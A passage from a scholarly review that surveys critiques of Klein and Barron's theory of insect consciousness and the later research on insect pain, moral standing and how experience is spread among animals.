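Adamo also calls Klein and Barron's definition of subjective experience unusually liberal and says that someone could use it to argue that some modern robots have experiences. She had already asked in the title of her letter to PNAS whether the original paper had explained consciousness or redefined it.

Cruse and Schilling (2016), in *No proof for subjective experience in insects*, give the example of their artificial neural network, reaCog, which controls a six-legged walking robot. It selects actions, navigates and learns, and its possible actions compete without any inner spectator to choose between them. It can also invent new behaviours and plan ahead by simulating actions internally with a model of the robot's body, as Cruse and Schilling (2013) explain in *How and to what end may consciousness contribute to action?*

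Cruse and Schilling think that reaCog has some "access consciousness", meaning roughly that information is available for use across the system. They found no grounds for saying that it has subjective experience, but they argue that Klein and Barron's account implies that it does.

Cruse and Schilling's list of functions does not include registering bodily needs such as hunger, which Klein and Barron's theory requires. But this omission is a weak defence of the theory, because an engineer could give the robot a battery gauge and let a low charge change its choices. Klein and Barron do not discuss reaCog in their joint response. They say only that the relevant functions should be closely tied to particular biological problems and to the way evolution solved them.

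That remark anticipates their 2025 position that a system must perform the functions in the right way. Klein and Barron note that deep reinforcement learning, in which an artificial network learns which actions bring reward, closely resembles what they think the insect brain does. They say most such networks pass information in one direction, without the feedback loops of animal brains. They leave open whether any non-biological system has the required process. This requirement lets them resist the robot objection, but until they can describe the process, they cannot show that bees have it and reaCog does not.

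Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, answer comparisons with robots more generally. They argue that engineers know what result they want and can reach it by a route that evolution never took, so a machine that recognises faces does not show that people do so without consciously seeing them. This is a fair point, but it only removes the robot comparison as evidence against insect consciousness. Chittka and colleagues add that if insects can learn, pay attention and solve problems without experience, it is harder to explain human consciousness as useful for those tasks. A sceptic could accept this and hold that human experience evolved for some other reason.

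### Acting on a square that nobody saw

Cruse and Schilling also argue that functions are an unreliable guide to experience even in people. They describe an experiment that Elizabeth Fehrer and David Raab first carried out in 1962. Participants learned to press a button when a single square appeared on a screen, but not when two squares appeared, one on each side of that position. The experimenters then showed the single square for about 30 milliseconds, followed by the two squares for longer. Participants said they had seen only the two squares, but still pressed the button.

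The later squares apparently kept participants from experiencing the first one, an effect psychologists call masking, but did not stop them from responding to it. Cruse and Schilling conclude that insects might likewise perform the functions that Klein and Barron describe without experiencing anything.

The experiment shows that responding to something is poor evidence of having experienced it. It provides less evidence about the capacity for experience, because the participants were conscious throughout and saw the two squares. To challenge Klein and Barron directly, Cruse and Schilling would need a case in which the whole control system worked normally and the person experienced nothing.

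### Navigation without a map

Cruse and Schilling's other objection is that bees and ants do not need an integrated model to find their way. An insect can keep a running total of the distance and direction it has travelled. For example, suppose a bee flies 300 metres east and then 400 metres north:

outward journey: (300, 0) + (0, 400) = (300, 400)

way home: (−300, −400), a straight flight of √(300² + 400²) = 500 metres

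The bee can store the total from its outward trip to find the food again, and use remembered views to correct its course near the goal. None of this requires a map of how landmarks lie in relation to each other. Cruse and Schilling say that relatively simple, decentralised circuits can explain how bees and ants navigate. They acknowledge that other researchers, including Menzel, have proposed a common frame of reference in honey bees.

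Klein and Barron do not answer this objection in their joint response either, but they had partly answered it in the target article, where they said that an animal can build its model from moment to moment and need not store it. But they had also contrasted insects with nematodes, which they said could not form spatial relations "between arbitrary objects", and Cruse and Schilling see no evidence that insects can do this. In 2025 Klein and Barron made a weaker claim, which requires the insect to hold a heading, correct for its own movement and represent the world from where it is.

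Later research supports this weaker claim fairly well. In 2017 Thomas Stone and colleagues used the anatomy of the central complex to model how the bee brain could keep the running total. Klein and Barron also cite evidence that the mushroom bodies influence whether an insect turns towards or away from an object represented in the central complex. Hunger changes the output of the mushroom bodies, so information about space, past experience and present need all affect steering.

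This integration need not involve a single model, because several simple circuits could each do their own calculation and combine only their results. The fruit fly's wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not whether they represent space, value and need in a common form, so it does not settle whether there is a single model.

### Zombies and Morgan's Canon

In 2008 Allen-Hermanson asked whether bees might be "natural zombies", animals that behave in sophisticated ways but experience nothing. Hill thinks insects still look like zombies, because their behaviour is too unlike the human behaviour that reveals consciousness. Cruse and Schilling, who had also criticised the original paper in a letter to PNAS, say that each person can be certain only of their own experience. In their view, people can attribute experience to other humans because all humans have the same kind of brain, but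 until scientists know which features of that brain produce experience, they can only speculate about insects.

Klein and Barron think the zombie worry has two sources, the first of which is the hard problem. They describe themselves as "Type-C materialists", the philosopher David Chalmers's label for people who accept that nobody can yet see how physical processes explain experience, but expect the gap to close as science advances. They are therefore unimpressed by arguments that start from people's ability to imagine zombies. The target article compares the hard problem to the old puzzle of what separates living from non-living matter, which lost its force once physiology had better concepts.

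This answers someone who thinks that an exact physical copy of a conscious person might lack experience, but not someone who doubts that bees have it. Bees are not copies of people, so a materialist can consistently believe that they lack whatever physical process produces experience. Tye (2016), who is sympathetic to Klein and Barron's conclusion, makes the related point in *Are insects sentient?* that the functions Merker describes might accompany experience in creatures like us but not in creatures with different brains.

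Klein and Barron suspect that the second source is Morgan's Canon, the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan's advice not to explain an animal's behaviour by a "higher" mental process if a "lower" one would do. They object that the Canon counts against insect experience only if experience is a higher process. They think experience is ancient and widespread, so a critic who uses the Canon is assuming the point in dispute. They add that Morgan later allowed appeals to higher processes when there was independent evidence for them, and they believe that comparing brains provides such evidence.

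Klein and Barron are right that Morgan's Canon cannot settle the question. But their independent evidence is the analogy with the midbrain, which will not persuade anyone who already doubts it. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* (2025) goes further and proposes that researchers begin by assuming that many animals are conscious. This would put the burden of proof on sceptics but provide no new evidence about bees.

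### Social bonds, appearances and difficult choices

Some commentators looked for signs of experience in behaviour instead. The biophysicist Hans van Hateren argued in 2016 that the similarities between insects and vertebrates show only an advanced form of agency. He thinks experience may require social bonding in which animals communicate their own state and goals to each other, which insects presumably lack. Klein and Barron agree that such communication could be a sign of consciousness, but see no reason to require it, because an animal's experiences belong to that animal whether or not it shares them.

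Tye recommends looking for metacognition, an animal's grasp of its own mental states. For example, an animal might earn a reward by matching the colour an object appears to have in unusual light to the real colour of another object. Success would suggest that things appear to the animal in certain ways, so it must be conscious of them. An animal that failed could still be conscious, because, like an infant, it could have experiences without being able to think about them.

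Clint Perry and Barron had already tested honey bees for something like metacognition. In their experiment, published in 2013, a bee could choose between visual targets or leave the trial. A correct choice brought sugar and a wrong one brought bitter quinine. In the easy trials, according to Discover's *Honey bees selectively avoid difficult choices* (2013), the rewarded target was clearly above or below a visual reference. Bees left more often when the task was harder, and they did better overall when they could leave. Perry and Barron (2012), in *Honey bees avoiding decisions*, reported that only a subset of bees did this, but those bees carried the option over to a new task.

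In Macquarie University's *Honey bees demonstrate decision making process to avoid difficult choices*, Barron said the results suggested that bees took the test only "when they were confident of getting it right". By 2016 he and Klein were more cautious, arguing that a bee might leave by default whenever it cannot tell the targets apart and finds them equally attractive, without representing its own uncertainty. Bees might also have learned to leave through a series of simple associations.

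Perry did not think the associative explanation was clearly simpler. In *What bees don't know can help them*, published in The Conversation, he pointed out that this explanation still requires bees to distinguish difficult trials from easy ones and weight them differently. He thought that computing uncertainty might be just as easy for a brain, and that only studies of the brain could show which explanation was right.

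This is also why Klein and Barron believe no behavioural test will be enough by itself. The same behaviour can come from very different processes, so researchers need to know how the animal produces it. Klein and Barron therefore recommend combining behavioural experiments with studies of the brain. They particularly praise research on selective attention in insects, which has found activity in a bee's visual system that precedes its choice between two objects.

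### Birch's clusters of abilities

In *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2020) does not think behavioural evidence needs this much support from neuroscience. He also thinks Klein and Barron commit to a theory too early. The best evidence about consciousness comes from people who can report their experiences, but those people have complete human brains. A theory undemanding enough to include insects has to rely on weaker evidence, from people who cannot report their experiences.

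Birch starts from a more modest assumption, which he calls the facilitation hypothesis: consciously perceiving a stimulus makes a group of mental abilities easier to use on that stimulus than unconsciously perceiving it does. He suggests three candidates and reviews the evidence for each:

| Ability | Link with consciousness in people | Evidence in bees |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the time between two separate stimuli | People learned to time a blink to a puff of air one second after a tone only if they noticed the connection | Honey bees link an odour with sugar about five seconds later, but may not learn the interval. In another task, bumblebees waited longer when rewards were further apart |
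| Quickly learning that a rule has reversed | People adapted within 100 trials only if they consciously saw the cues | Well established |
| Linking different senses | Disputed | Bumblebees trained on a pattern of scent preferred the same pattern when they saw it |

A critic could accept that bees have these abilities but say that they use them unconsciously, so Birch proposes masking the stimuli, as in the experiment with the squares. If masking removed all the abilities linked to consciousness but left simpler kinds of learning intact, bees would show the same pattern as people. When he wrote, nobody had tested whether masking affects these abilities in bees, and he did not take a side on whether bees are conscious.

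His proposal would give much better evidence than a list of impressive behaviours. But masking might also weaken the signal from a stimulus, and the more demanding abilities might fail first for that reason alone. Researchers would need to show that an equally weak but unmasked signal does not have the same effect.

Birch's disagreement with Klein and Barron is smaller than it looks. Birch says that behaviour can provide evidence of experience even when scientists know little about the brain processes behind it. Klein and Barron deny that behaviour alone can separate conscious animals from the rest. They could both be right, since evidence can be useful without being decisive. Birch's masking experiments would also reveal something about how bees process information.

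### The evidence that Chittka and colleagues reviewed

Chittka and colleagues combine many indicators of experience instead of looking for a single group of indicators that all disappear under masking. In one experiment, bumblebees learned that a blue target held sugar and a green one did not. Bees given an unexpected drop of sugar before the test flew faster to an ambiguous turquoise target, as if they were more optimistic, and the effect depended on dopamine. Bumblebees also repeatedly rolled small balls without reward and adjusted their flight through narrow gaps to fit their own body size. Chittka and colleagues conclude that such findings make insect experience increasingly probable, though not certain.

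It is hard to know how much each finding should count. Chittka and colleagues themselves give learned helplessness as a warning example. An animal showing it stops trying to escape something unpleasant after repeated failures. This looks like despair, but researchers have produced it in headless cockroaches. The findings also come from different species, and the group would ideally like to see the various indicators in the same one.

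They suggest one test with a clearer connection to human consciousness. If a person repeatedly hears three identical tones followed by a different one, a run of four identical tones breaks the pattern. The human brain's response to the broken pattern is linked to awareness, whereas its response to a single odd tone also occurs during unconsciousness. Researchers have found that fruit flies respond to single odd stimuli, but as of 2025 they had not tested flies with a broken pattern.

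## Insect pain, moral standing and the spread of experience among animals, 2016 to 2026

An insect could have experiences without feeling pain. Klein and Barron argued only that insects have the capacity for experience, and Tye noted in his commentary that they did not address whether insects feel pain, or which insects do. Other commentators discussed the question, partly because much of the ethics of killing and farming insects depends on it.

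### Moods without feelings

In Merker's theory, an animal's needs affect which targets and actions it selects. Paul and Mendl (2016) point out in *If insects have phenomenal consciousness, could they suffer?* that needs could have this effect without pleasant or unpleasant feelings. Food might look larger or more intense to a hungry animal. Alternatively, feelings might have evolved before perceptual experience, as a common scale for comparing actions, or the two might have evolved together. A conscious insect could suffer only if one of these last two accounts is right.

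Some insects behave as if they have moods. In 2011 Melissa Bateson and colleagues shook honey bees to simulate a predator's attack. The shaken bees were more likely to reject ambiguous stimuli, much as an anxious person expects the worst. People seem to base such judgements partly on their feelings, so bees might too.

Paul and Mendl do not find this conclusive, because even people can show the effects of an emotion without feeling it. In a 2005 experiment, Piotr Winkielman and colleagues showed people happy or angry faces that they did not consciously see. The faces affected how much of a sweet drink people drank and what they would pay for it, but not how much pleasure they felt while drinking. In fruit flies, dopamine neurons that register whether a stimulus is good or bad might similarly shift the balance between approach and avoidance without any feeling. The human experiment shows that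 one effect of emotion can occur without a change in feeling, but not that an animal could have the whole range of such effects and feel nothing.

### Hermit crabs and electric shocks

Elwood (2016), in *Might insects experience pain?*, draws on evidence from crustaceans, the closest relatives of insects discussed in the debate. He separates pain from nociception, the ability to detect harmful stimuli and respond to them. Nematodes, for example, move away from harmful stimuli, but Klein and Barron do not conclude that nematodes feel anything. Elwood therefore looks for responses too flexible to be reflexes.

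Hermit crabs live in empty shells and are choosy about their quality. In 2009 Elwood and a colleague gave crabs electric shocks on the abdomen, and crabs in poor shells were more likely to leave them than crabs in good ones. In a later experiment, crabs shocked in water that smelled of a predator were less likely to leave their shells than crabs shocked in water that smelled of a harmless animal or had no odour.

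The crabs' response to a shock depended on what they stood to lose, which a fixed reflex cannot explain. A circuit could still weigh the shock against the danger without the crab feeling pain, and Elwood concludes only that pain in arthropods is possible. But the result should be stronger evidence of pain for someone who accepts Klein and Barron's theory, since the crabs seem to weigh the shock together with their other needs.

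### Pain as a sensation like hunger

In their response, Klein and Barron say that the word "pain" has several meanings. In the most basic sense, pain is a sensation that helps an animal protect its body from injury. They group it with hunger, thirst, breathlessness and other sensations that help keep the body in a safe condition. They think it is "obvious" that insects feel pain in this sense, and are puzzled that people deny it so strongly. They argue that anyone who accepted that fish are conscious would hardly doubt that fish get hungry, and that pain should be treated the same way.

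Klein and Barron do not claim that insects suffer. They say that if suffering is something more than pain, an animal capable of both arguably deserves more concern than one that only feels pain.

"Obvious" is too strong even if insects are conscious, because a bodily need can change what a conscious animal does without the animal feeling it. Klein and Barron think experience is made possible by a model that includes bodily needs, which gives a reason to expect insects to feel pain. But they would still have to show that signals of injury reach that model.

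### Adamo's case against insect pain

Adamo (2019), in *Is it pain if it does not hurt?*, argues that insect brains do not combine these signals in the right way. She starts with people, who can say when something hurts. Hélène Bastuji and colleagues gave laser pulses to patients with electrodes inside their skulls and asked them to move as soon as they felt pain. Activity in the insula and the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, began more than 120 milliseconds before the earliest movements. After allowing for the time needed to move, the researchers concluded that this activity came before awareness. According to Adamo, pain arises a fraction of a second later, when a wider network, including several areas of cortex, combines the sensory and emotional signals with memory and other information.

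In the fruit fly, an electric shock activates both the mushroom bodies and part of the central complex, but the two are not directly connected. Each also has few output neurons. For example, a honey bee's mushroom bodies contain about 170,000 internal neurons and only a few hundred that carry signals out. Adamo concludes that insects process harmful stimuli in parallel and probably lack the network that turns nociception into pain.

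She also thinks pain would be expensive for an insect. If it required only 100 extra neurons, the addition to the brain would be:

fruit fly: 100 ÷ 100,000 = 0.1%

human: 100 ÷ 86 billion ≈ 0.0000001%

Using neurons that already do other work could reduce the energy needed, but Adamo says the extra wiring would still use some. This energy use is a reason to expect insects to have simple circuits, but it isn't evidence that simple circuits cannot produce pain.

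The argument from wiring is stronger, and it challenges both the claim about pain and Klein and Barron's 2025 theory, which relies on the same two regions, the mushroom bodies and the central complex, working together. Adamo acknowledges that the two are indirectly connected and that a poorly understood area between them may do more than researchers realise. She cites a proposal that the mushroom bodies send the central complex only a signal of how attractive something is. That might be enough to guide an insect away from harm. Whether it is enough for pain depends on how much integration pain requires, and studies of people cannot establish the minimum. Adamo accepts that using the human brain as the standard makes every other brain look inadequate, and that insects might have a modest form of pain without distress or sadness.

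Her behavioural evidence includes adult insects that walk on damaged limbs and insects that keep feeding while something eats them. Much of it comes from a 1984 paper by Craig Eisemann and colleagues. In *The Era Beyond Eisemann et al. (1984)*, Rowe describes that paper as the main source for the view that insects do not feel pain. But other insects do respond to injury. Adamo notes that injured larvae can become more sensitive to harmful stimuli and react to harmless ones. Chittka and colleagues report similar hypersensitivity in fruit flies. They also describe crickets that behaved as if depressed after repeatedly losing fights, and were more resilient when given drugs that act on the serotonin system.

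### Eight criteria for pain

Birch and colleagues proposed a more systematic way to weigh such evidence in 2021, in a report on octopuses, crabs and their relatives that helped to bring these animals under the United Kingdom's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. They listed eight criteria, four about the nervous system and four about behaviour. Gibbons, Crump and colleagues (2022), in *Can insects feel pain?*, applied the list to six orders of insects, drawing on more than 350 studies. Two orders did best, each meeting six criteria with high or very high confidence in adults:

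| Criterion | Cockroaches and termites | Flies and mosquitoes |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that respond specifically to harmful stimuli | Met | Met |
| Brain regions that integrate different senses | Met | Met |
| Pathways from those neurons to those regions | Met | Met |
| Painkillers or the animal's own chemistry can change its response to harm | Met | Met |
| Weighing harm against possible rewards | Uncertain | Met |
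| Flexible protection of an injury, such as grooming or guarding it | Met | Uncertain |
| Learning to avoid harm by association | Met | Met |
| Seeking out painkillers when injured | Uncertain | Uncertain |

In Barrett, Chittka and colleagues' *Short research summary* of the review, the reviewers say they found no good evidence that any insect failed any criterion, so "uncertain" does not mean that the insects failed. Meghan Barrett, one of the reviewers, explains that the reviewers would call pain unlikely if high-quality studies showed an insect failing all eight criteria, and unknown if nobody had done the studies. There are almost no data on whether insects seek out painkillers. Researchers can be more confident that the nematode *C. elegans* fails the second criterion, because they have a complete map of its nervous system.

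Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023), in *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects’ welfare?*, say that pain becomes more likely with each criterion an animal meets. But the criteria are not independent, because an animal that meets the third must also meet the first two. Meeting six is therefore weaker evidence than meeting six independent criteria would be. Barrett gives more weight to the integration of harmful signals and to trade-offs like those the hermit crabs made.

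The criteria also do not settle Adamo's question of whether several regions that integrate information work together. They test whether signals of harm reach such a region, and insects clearly pass. But an insect could meet all eight criteria even if these regions did not work together.

### Precaution without proof

Under the framework, an animal that meets five of the eight criteria with high or very high confidence should count as sentient in animal welfare law. In *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that meeting five criteria does not prove sentience and need not even make it more likely than not. Unconscious people meet the first four criteria, and rats and cats without most of their forebrain can meet individual behavioural criteria. The threshold is meant to identify cases in which it would be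 reckless to ignore the risk of causing suffering.

Fischer and colleagues defend the threshold with a historical comparison. In 1970 the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to birds, though not to those used in research or agriculture. They calculate that, on the evidence available in 1969, birds would have met only three of the eight criteria with enough confidence, whereas insects as a class now meet seven. Fischer and colleagues argue that if legislators were right to protect birds then, it is hard to object to some protection for insects now.

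The comparison is a good argument against demanding proof, but a less persuasive defence of the number five. Birds are vertebrates with brains much more like those of mammals, so legislators in 1970 had reasons not on the list to think birds could suffer.

In April 2024, philosophers including Birch launched the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which applies similar reasoning to consciousness in general. Its signatories see at least a realistic possibility of conscious experience in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. They say it is irresponsible to ignore that possibility in decisions that affect these animals. This position is far weaker than Klein and Barron's conclusion, so someone who rejects their argument could still sign the declaration.

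In the later article *Invertebrate Consciousness*, Paul and Mendl warn against treating welfare research as a substitute for finding out which animals are conscious. They think knowing this would help direct concern to the right animals, and they doubt that complex cognition is necessarily a good sign of consciousness.

### What people would owe to insects

In his 2016 commentary, *What if Klein & Barron are right about insect sentience?*, the philosopher Bob Fischer raised an ethical problem. Many ethicists hold that sentient animals deserve moral consideration for their own sake. Fischer argues that if insects can feel pain, this standard approach has implausible results, and philosophers need an alternative. People kill enormous numbers of insects, mostly by accident. Even if each insect mattered very little, their combined moral importance could outweigh almost anything people wanted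 to do.

Lamey (2016), in *Subjective experience and moral standing*, considers insects that have experiences but feel neither pleasure nor pain. Ethicists had usually assumed that experience and the capacity to suffer occur together. To separate them, Lamey imagines a conscious creature that could feel pleasure and pain but never does. He thinks killing it painlessly would still need a justification, since it has a point of view, motivations and goals. He therefore gives merely conscious insects some moral standing, less than animals that can suffer but more than plants.

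Lamey's example does not quite support this conclusion. The creature he imagines can feel pleasure, so death might deprive it of future pleasures, whereas an insect that could never feel pleasure would have none to lose. The creature also has goals, and perhaps these matter as well as experience. In practice, Lamey would let a mosquito out of the house if it were easy, but kill one that landed on his arm. He thinks an animal loses little by dying if its mental life has few connections over time, such as memories or long-held desires.

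Klein and Barron agree that how much people owe to insects depends on what insects experience. They describe two ways to rank animals. One puts insects and mammals on the same scale, so it makes sense to ask how many fleas someone may kill to improve a dog's life. The other puts insects in a lower tier, so mammals always come first. Using the same scale does not solve Fischer's problem, because enough fleas would outweigh the dog. Using tiers solves it, but would let a trivial benefit to one dog justify any amount of insect suffering.

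Klein and Barron also suggest that people might owe duties to invertebrates in aggregate. Much of human morality reflects how long people live and how heavily they invest in their children, and most invertebrates do not live or raise young this way. People might therefore have a duty to honey bees not to drive them extinct with pesticides, even if no particular bee attracts much sympathy. Klein and Barron find it implausible, however, that a hive has moral standing as an individual.

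The proposed duty to prevent extinction would avoid the conclusion that ordinary life is a moral catastrophe, because people can kill huge numbers of insects without threatening a species. This answers Fischer on killing but not on suffering, because it ignores the individual experiences that gave rise to the problem. A farm could cause pain to billions of insects without violating this duty if their population stayed stable. An insect's short life may make its death less bad, but it does not lessen its pain. If the duty also covered the total pain of all the insects, their numbers would matter again.

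The problem was still open in 2026. By then, Birch had proposed that people should take sentient insects seriously, but that insects have no right against harm necessary for health or agriculture. Pepper criticised this view in *In Defence of Robust Rights for All Sentient Creatures* (2026).

Fischer came to take insect pain more seriously. In Asterisk's *The Case for Insect Consciousness*, he recalls that he used to argue against it more often than for it. In 2021 he began comparing the probability and intensity of pain across species, and found that insects differed less from many other animals than he had expected. An entomologist also persuaded him that some popular arguments against insect pain were weak. For example, people cite male praying mantises that keep mating while the female eats them, but overlook how often the males fight fiercely. Fischer's change of mind makes the problem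 he raised in 2016 more pressing, since he had presented it as a consequence of Klein and Barron being right.

### Octopuses, crabs and a possible common ancestor

In *Cephalopods are best candidates for invertebrate consciousness*, Mather and Carere (2016) were surprised that Klein and Barron had left out octopuses and squid, which have large central brains and flexible behaviour. Injured octopuses tend their wounds, guard the injured arm and withdraw from touch for at least a day. The researchers who observed this cautioned that it might be nociception without pain. Canada had given cephalopods the same consideration as vertebrates in animal experiments since 1991, and the European Union included them in its rules in 2010. Klein and Barron welcomed Mather and Carere's addition of cephalopods. But the case for octopuses does little to support their claim about insects, because much of it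 rests on large brains and sophisticated learning, which they do not think experience requires.

Søvik and Perry (2016), in *The evolutionary history of consciousness*, asked what Klein and Barron's theory implies about how often experience evolved. If experience requires a central nervous system that combines sensation and movement, it arose only among bilaterians, the group that includes worms, insects, molluscs and vertebrates. Either a common ancestor of insects and vertebrates was sentient, or sentience evolved more than once.

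If there was a single sentient ancestor, many of its descendants, such as nematodes, must have lost sentience, since most major groups lack the dense brain centres the theory seems to require. Søvik and Perry think the evidence favours separate origins, but suggest studying insects that have evolved extremely small brains, including some whose neurons lack nuclei. If such insects kept the same integration with very few neurons, a single ancient origin would be more plausible.

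Klein and Barron want researchers to study crustaceans next, because they are close enough to insects for a detailed comparison. They also recommend molluscs, whose nervous systems, bodies and ways of life vary more than those of any other major animal group. A slug and an octopus share an ancestor but have very different brains. Veit's *Towards a Comparative Study of Animal Consciousness* (2022) likewise compares arthropods with gastropods, the group that includes snails and slugs, to investigate how consciousness began.

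Such comparisons can show when a type of brain organisation evolved and what it allows animals to do. To show when experience evolved, researchers also need a sign of experience that does not depend on Klein and Barron's theory. Paul and Mendl suggested one in 2016. Some people with blindsight can adjust their grip to an object or avoid an obstacle they say they cannot see, but fail if they must wait briefly before acting. Animals that act accurately after a similar delay might therefore be conscious of the target. Jumping spiders, which take detours to reach their prey, may be an example, though their brains could store a target's position without any experience of it.
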